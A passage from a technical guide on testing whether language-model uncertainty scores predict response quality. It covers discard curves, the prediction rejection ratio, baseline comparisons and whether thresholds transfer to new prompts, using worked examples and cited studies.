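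Which variables to adjust for should depend on what users already know and what might change. A hospital knows which department a question came from, so it should check whether the uncertainty score adds information within a department. It doesn't know in advance which questions the chatbot will get wrong, so it shouldn't adjust for that.

Zhou and colleagues corrected their reward models' scores by subtracting each language's average. With a single cutoff, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates shrank from an average of 33.4 percentage points to 11.6. The correction made sense because the content was the same in every language. In ordinary use, a chatbot may really give worse answers in Hindi than in English, and subtracting the averages would erase a difference in quality that a good uncertainty measure should predict.

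## Discard curves, baselines and thresholds

The four quartile means use only a small part of the data a researcher collects for the check. With an uncertainty value and a reliable grade for every prompt, the researcher can also measure how much quality improves when a system sets aside the most uncertain prompts, test whether a measure that takes less compute would work as well, and choose an uncertainty cutoff.

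### The discard test

The discard test removes the most uncertain prompts, averages the quality of the rest, and repeats this with larger and larger shares removed. Haynes and colleagues, who plot the error instead of the quality, summarise the resulting curve with two numbers. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the error among the remaining cases at the $i$-th of $N$ discard fractions. The monotonicity fraction (MF) and the average discard improvement (DI) are

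$$\text{MF} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\mathbb{1}[\varepsilon_i \ge \varepsilon_{i+1}], \qquad \text{DI} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_{i+1}).$$

MF is the share of steps at which the error doesn't rise, and DI is the average fall in error. The table shows both measures for the earlier example of four groups with mean qualities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.55, with error defined as 1 minus quality.

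| Share discarded | Groups kept | Error | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Q1 to Q4 | 0.3025 | |
| 25% | Q1 to Q3 | 0.2533 | 0.0492 |
| 50% | Q1 and Q2 | 0.2500 | 0.0033 |
| 75% | Q1 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |

The error falls at all three steps, so MF is 1, and DI is 0.034. Yet these groups fail the quartile check, because Q3 has better responses than Q2. The quartile check compares each group with the one before it, whereas the discard test compares it with the average of all the more certain groups. If $M_k$ is the mean quality of the first $k$ groups, then

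$$M_{k+1} - M_k = \frac{\bar q_{k+1} - M_k}{k+1}.$$

Q3's quality of 0.74 is above Q2's 0.70 but below 0.75, the average of Q1 and Q2, so discarding Q3 still lowers the error. If Q3 had a quality of 0.76, discarding it would raise the error slightly and MF would drop to 2/3. Any measure that passes the quartile check has an MF of 1 at the same cut points, but the reverse doesn't hold.

The discard test is therefore easier to pass by luck. If the group means are equally precise and roughly normal, each of the three comparisons is like an independent coin toss for a useless measure. Such a measure has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching an MF of 1, compared with a 1 in 24 chance of passing the quartile check.

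DI has a different weakness. It depends only on the two ends of the curve and the number of steps, because the errors in the middle of the sum cancel, leaving $(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_N)/(N-1)$. With quartiles, it is the gap between Q1's quality and the overall mean, divided by three. Haynes and colleagues show how this can mislead. They tested four ways of estimating uncertainty on artificial data, and three had an MF of 1 and a DI between 0.176 and 0.187. The fourth, which reruns a neural network with random parts switched off, had an MF of only 0.3 but still a positive DI (0.019). Its error usually rose as more cases were discarded, until one large drop between the 80% and 90% marks outweighed the rises. They recommend always reporting both MF and DI.

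The curve can also help someone choose a cutoff. In the same example, discarding at least 30% of the cases brought the error below 1.0 for the three better methods. A forecaster who could accept an error of up to 1.0 would look up the uncertainty value at the 30% mark, then use the network for cases below that value and another forecasting method for cases above it.

### When a system has an alternative

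Such a cutoff is more useful when the alternative works well. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (January 2026), the alternative is a document search. As the cutoff rises, more questions skip the search, and the average accuracy of answers given without it falls. The paper presents this as evidence that uncertainty can be used to decide when to search.

Its own experiments give weaker support. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.9% accuracy over five question sets when it searched only above a cutoff of 0.001, and 37.8% when it searched for every question. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.3% and 39.8%. The larger model gained more on TriviaQA, where it scored 67.2% with a cutoff of 0.01 and 64.6% when it always searched. The clearer benefit was in the number of searches, because at that cutoff the larger model skipped about 30% of them with no loss of average accuracy.

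The paper's own analysis suggests why a steep curve can lead to so small a gain. Searching is worthwhile only if

$$P_{\text{ret}} \cdot P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}},$$

where $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance of finding the right documents, $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the chance of answering correctly from them, and $P_{\text{param}}$ is the chance of answering correctly without them. The discard curve concerns only the right-hand side. A question that the model can't answer may also be one for which the search finds nothing useful.

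### The prediction rejection ratio

A discard curve can look good simply because the model is good. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) adjusts for this by placing the curve between two others. One is for discarding prompts at random. The other is for an oracle, an imaginary measure that knows the quality of every response and discards the worst ones first. As *ReDAct* (2026), a study of agents that pass uncertain decisions to a larger model, writes it,

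$$\text{PRR} = \frac{AUC_{\text{unc}} - AUC_{\text{rnd}}}{AUC_{\text{oracle}} - AUC_{\text{rnd}}},$$

where each $AUC$ is the area under one of the curves. Malinin and Gales, who describe the ratio in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), explain that 1 is optimal, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value means that uncertainty is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

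In this example, ten answers are sorted from most to least certain, and the fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong. The table shows the accuracy of the answers that remain as the least certain are discarded.

| Answers kept | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The measure | 70% | 78% | 75% | 86% | 83% | 80% |
| Oracle | 70% | 78% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

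Using the average of each row as its area gives 70%, 78.6% and 89.2%, so the PRR is 8.6/19.2, or 0.45. If the researcher kept discarding answers until only one was left, the PRR would be 0.62.

Published studies differ in how much of the discard curve they use. ReDAct stops at 50% because discarding too much can inflate the quality of what remains. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) also stops there, on the grounds that few real systems could reject more than half of their responses. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole range and assign a quality of 1 to the point where no responses remain. They also keep tied responses in their original order, so the order of the data file can affect the result for a measure with many ties. PRRs from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same conventions. Unlike AUROC, PRR needs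 no cutoff between right and wrong when quality is continuous.

PRR can differ widely between measures that all show a steady fall in quality. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the uncertainty of each span (a stretch of text that makes a single claim) from a language model's internal activations. Five people independently checked 2,000 spans against outside sources and found 18.6% of them wrong. The next table shows the error rate among the spans left after discarding the most uncertain ones, for four of the seven measures compared. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its claim is correct.

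| Measure | 80% kept | 60% kept | 40% kept | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPANUQ | 10.5% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 0.59 |
| Token entropy | 15.2% | 13.1% | 11.8% | 0.25 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 16.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% | 0.18 |
| P(True) | 16.8% | 15.3% | 14.0% | 0.14 |

The error rate falls at every step for all seven measures, so each has an MF of 1 at these cut points. Subtracting each cumulative total from the next gives the error rate of each separate group. For SPANUQ, the rates are about 6% in the most certain 40% of spans, 11% and 18% in the next two fifths, and 51% in the most uncertain fifth. For P(True), the rates in the same groups are 14%, 18%, 21% and 26%. Both sets of rates rise with uncertainty, but someone checking only the most uncertain fifth would find about twice as many errors with SPANUQ.

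### Why no measure can reach the oracle

A PRR of 0.59 is well below the oracle's score of 1, but part of that gap can't be closed. The oracle ranks responses by their actual quality, while an uncertainty measure can at best rank them by their expected quality.

In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) show how much this matters for models that predict the properties of molecules. They drew random errors from bell curves of known width, so the uncertainties were correct by construction. Even so, the rank correlation between the uncertainties and the sizes of the individual errors was only about 0.55. It dropped to 0.31 when the largest uncertainty was three times the smallest, which they consider a more realistic range for chemical data. The correlation is low because a wide bell curve still produces many small errors. When they averaged 100 errors at each level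 of uncertainty, the correlation was almost perfect.

The same limit applies to answers that are right or wrong. If a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the prompts and a 50% chance on the other half, a measure that scores prompts by these exact chances has a PRR of 0.39 over the first 50% of discards. If every prompt has a 70% chance, the measure gives them all the same score, and its PRR is 0.

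Without a realistic ceiling, researchers can interpret similar correlations in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one study that took rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign of useful uncertainties, and another that obtained 0.52 and warned against relying on the order. To address this, they simulate a reference value by drawing new errors from the predicted uncertainties, calculating the correlation, and averaging over about 1,000 repetitions. This average is the correlation to expect if the uncertainties are correct. They note that the chemist Pascal Pernot proposed replacing the oracle in discard curves with the same kind of simulated reference.

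For a language model that states probabilities, the researcher can mark each answer right or wrong at random according to its stated probability and compute the PRR from these simulated grades. A measure such as entropy needs recalibration first. If the budget allows several graded responses per prompt, the researcher can also rank the prompts by their success rate on one batch of responses and compute the PRR of that ranking on another batch. This roughly estimates how well a good prompt-level measure could do, although a small first batch would make the estimate too low.

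The choice of prompts also affects the result. Rasmussen and colleagues obtained rank correlations of 0.05 and 0.65 from the same toy model by changing only the test set. Uncertainties that are close together are hard to rank correctly, so any measure will look worse on prompts of similar difficulty than on a mix of very easy and very hard ones.

### Comparing a measure with cheaper ones

A measure that passes the quartile check may still not be worth the money. Many measures require generating ten or more responses to each prompt, while counting the words in the prompt costs nothing. The table gives invented quality scores for two such measures on the same prompts.

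| Measure | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten responses | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Prompt length | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Both measures pass, but a doctor who read the replies in Q4 would find worse ones by sorting on prompt length. A useful comparison should include prompt length, response length, the probability of a single response and the model's stated confidence, all tested on the same prompts and grades. Because the measures share prompts, the researcher should resample the prompts, recalculate the PRR of both measures each time and look at the difference, since separate error bars can overlap even when one measure is reliably better.

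In the SPANUQ results, token entropy had a higher PRR than SelfCheckGPT against human judgements (0.25 compared with 0.18), even though it needs only the original response and SelfCheckGPT compares that response with ten others. But against the study's automatic labels, SelfCheckGPT had the higher AUROC (0.81 compared with 0.60). Those labels came from checking whether 20 sampled responses contradicted a claim, which probably favours a measure that also checks for contradictions between samples. SelfCheckGPT was at a disadvantage in both tests because it gave every span in a response the same score.

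Sometimes the data used to compute an uncertainty measure also contain a better baseline. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, studied seven models that judge whether an image, sometimes with a user's question, is unsafe. They asked for each judgement with 15 differently worded prompts and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the 15 scores. They then sorted the inputs into ten groups by uncertainty. For all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the models made more mistakes in the most uncertain group than in the least uncertain one. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points (39.8% against 48.1%) to 39 (13.0% against 52.1%).

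Weng and colleagues then tested whether the standard deviation could be used to decide when to abstain. They averaged the 15 scores to get one prediction per input, then discarded the most uncertain inputs according to each of three measures: the standard deviation, the entropy of the average score, and how close a single prompt's score was to 50%. On four summaries of the remaining error, entropy was best for 7 to 11 of the 14 combinations, and the standard deviation for 2 to 6. Across ten summaries, which also covered the quality of the probabilities, the standard deviation tied for the most wins once and never had the most on its own.

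One likely reason is that an input can score 0.5 with all 15 wordings. Its standard deviation is then 0, which suggests certainty, but its entropy is as high as possible. The two tests also count different mistakes. The comparison of groups counts the mistakes made with each wording, and averaging the scores corrects some of them. Comparing only the top and bottom groups would give good evidence that the standard deviation predicts mistakes, but it would not show that entropy, calculated from the same 15 scores, is usually the better guide to which inputs to set aside.

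### Whether any threshold will do

A chatbot that handles one message at a time needs a fixed threshold, such as "send the reply to a doctor if uncertainty is above 0.4", because it can't sort the day's messages into quartiles. Zhang and colleagues argue that a steady rise in errors makes this choice safe. They grouped the 2,000 checked spans by their automatic label, which is the share of sampled responses that contradict the claim, among those that address it.

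| Label | Spans | Judged wrong by people | Wrong among all spans up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 12.3% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% | 18.6% |

The first three columns are theirs, and the last is derived from those three. The error rate rises from each bin to the next, so they conclude that a user can set the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1 and be confident that higher scores mean a higher risk of error.

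The table supports the more limited claim that, at each of the four boundaries between bins, spans above the boundary are wrong much more often than those below it. But 78% of the spans are in the lowest bin, and the table can't be used to evaluate thresholds inside it. The increase from 36.1% to 47.0% is also only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the bins are based on the labels, which require 20 extra responses, rather than on the output of the network that would replace those labels. The discard results show that the network's scores put the spans in a useful order. But those results are for fixed shares of spans, so they don't give the error rate for spans the network scores below 0.4.

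Even if the error rate rose steadily with uncertainty, not every threshold would be acceptable. Filtering at 0.4 leaves spans with an error rate of 8.0%, not the 5.8% that Zhang and colleagues report, which is the rate below 0.2. None of the bin boundaries would be a suitable threshold for a hospital that could tolerate at most 5%. About a quarter of all errors are in the lowest bin, including false claims that the model repeats in every sample, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

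They also give better advice, which is to plot the discard curve on representative data and read off the threshold that fits the application's error limit. The limit should depend on the cost of a mistake. *SIEVES* (2026), which scores the visual evidence behind a model's answers, uses a simple formula for this:

$$\Phi_c = \frac{N_{\text{correct}} - c\,N_{\text{wrong}}}{N}.$$

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering is worthwhile if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies $p > c/(1+c)$. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the model should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

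### Moving a threshold to new prompts

A threshold that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, even if the measure ranks responses well on both. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues tested this for 19 measures in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025). They chose thresholds on 500 questions to catch a target share of the wrong answers (the recall), then applied them to 1,000 other questions. The average recall error is the gap between target and actual recall, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. The table shows some results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with thresholds chosen on three datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

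| Measure | Chosen on TriviaQA | Chosen on Natural Questions | Chosen on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Average token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

An error of 0.255 means that a threshold meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only about 55%. Only semantic entropy, two versions of eccentricity, and a measure that weights tokens by their importance had errors below 0.10 for every choice of dataset and both models tested. The pattern was less regular for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose semantic entropy thresholds worked slightly better when they came from either of the other datasets than from TriviaQA itself.

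Eccentricity had some of the worst rankings in the tests by Huang and colleagues, yet its thresholds had a low recall error here. A measure can have a low recall error without being useful. If uncertainty scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.2 would flag about 80% of both the wrong and the right answers on any dataset. The recall error should therefore appear beside the PRR or another measure of ranking.

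The false alarm rate can also exceed its target on new data. Weng and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would flag 5% of safe inputs as unsafe. On new safe inputs from the same benchmark, they flagged 5.4% to 6.0% on average, depending on how the researchers chose or combined the prompts. On a second benchmark, they flagged 16.2% to 17.4%. Recalibrating the scores on the first benchmark didn't help, since the rates on the second were then 17.4% and 19.5%.

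A threshold can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets thresholds meant to keep the error rate below a limit. The Qwen and Gemma models declined every question on one multiple-choice benchmark when they used thresholds from another. The same happened between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the pair for which Bakman and colleagues found fairly small recall errors. The results don't conflict, because keeping the error rate below a limit is a different requirement from catching a given share of the errors.

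Some thresholds transfer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, and applied them to another benchmark, FactScore. The error rates stayed close to their targets, especially the low ones. SIEVES applied a single threshold to answers from a different model on five datasets and found that it worked in many settings, though not well enough to guarantee an error limit. Thresholds probably transfer better between similar tasks. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests that a threshold on the probability of the most likely answer may fail when the number of options changes. That probability is always at least 50% with two options, but with ten, 50% can mean a clear preference.

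Changing the wording of the prompt is a separate risk. Bakman and colleagues found that adding earlier conversation or typing errors had little effect on the PRR of most measures, but adding an instruction to be confident lowered it, particularly for probability-based measures with GPT-4o-mini. They didn't test whether the thresholds still worked. Weng and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they applied a fixed cutoff of 0.5 to the scores from all 15 wordings. For the 10% of inputs whose scores varied most, 34% to 41% of the wordings gave a different verdict from the majority.

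A doctor who has time to read only a tenth of the replies can collect each day's replies and read the most uncertain tenth, instead of using a fixed threshold. This keeps the workload constant, but the error rate among the unread replies can still change. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) found that discarding the most uncertain 1% to 15% of texts improved a classifier's results on familiar data, but the gains were smaller and less stable for new languages and sources.

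A hospital that needs an error limit has to grade new replies for its own patients. If it picks 59 at random from those below the threshold and all are right, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such replies are wrong. If one is wrong, it needs a sample of 93 to reach the same conclusion. The sample must not include replies used to choose the threshold, and the hospital should repeat the check whenever the model, the prompt template or the mix of patients changes.

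### The tests side by side

| Test | Question it answers | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile check | Does mean quality fall from each quarter to the next? | One graded response per prompt | Chance, calibration, and patterns within a quarter |
| Trend test | Does quality tend to fall as uncertainty rises? | The same data, often a few hundred prompts | Reversals along the way |
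| Test of every step | Is every fall between quarters larger than chance would explain? | Often more than 1,000 prompts per quarter | Patterns within a quarter |
| Rank-calibration error and indication diagram | How far are the groups from the right order, and where? | Enough prompts for 10 to 20 groups | How much quality differs between groups |
| AUROC | How often is a wrong response more uncertain than a right one? | Right-or-wrong grades | Calibration, and which threshold to use |
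| Expected calibration error and reliability diagram | Do stated probabilities match how often answers are right? | Uncertainty in the form of a probability | Whether the measure separates good responses from bad |
| Brier score | How close are stated probabilities to the outcomes? | Probabilities and right-or-wrong grades | The source of a bad score, unless split into its terms |
| Two graded responses per prompt | Do prompts with the same confidence have different chances of success? | A second, independent response to each prompt | Which prompts have the lower chance |
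| Spread–skill plot | Does the predicted spread match the size of the errors? | A predicted spread and accurate reference values | Whether uncertain responses are worse on average |
| Discard curve, with MF and DI | How good are the responses that remain? | The same data as the quartile check | Reversals hidden by averaging, and how well the alternative works |
| Prediction rejection ratio | How much of the oracle's improvement does the measure achieve? | A fixed range of discards and a rule for ties | How much of that improvement is possible |
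| Simulated reference | What would correct uncertainties score on these prompts? | Stated probabilities or predicted error sizes | Whether a different measure would rank the prompts better |
| Baseline comparison | Is the measure better than a cheaper one? | Both measures on the same graded prompts | Whether either is good enough to use |
| Threshold transfer test | Does a threshold chosen on old prompts still work on new ones? | Graded responses from both sets | Prompts unlike those in either set |
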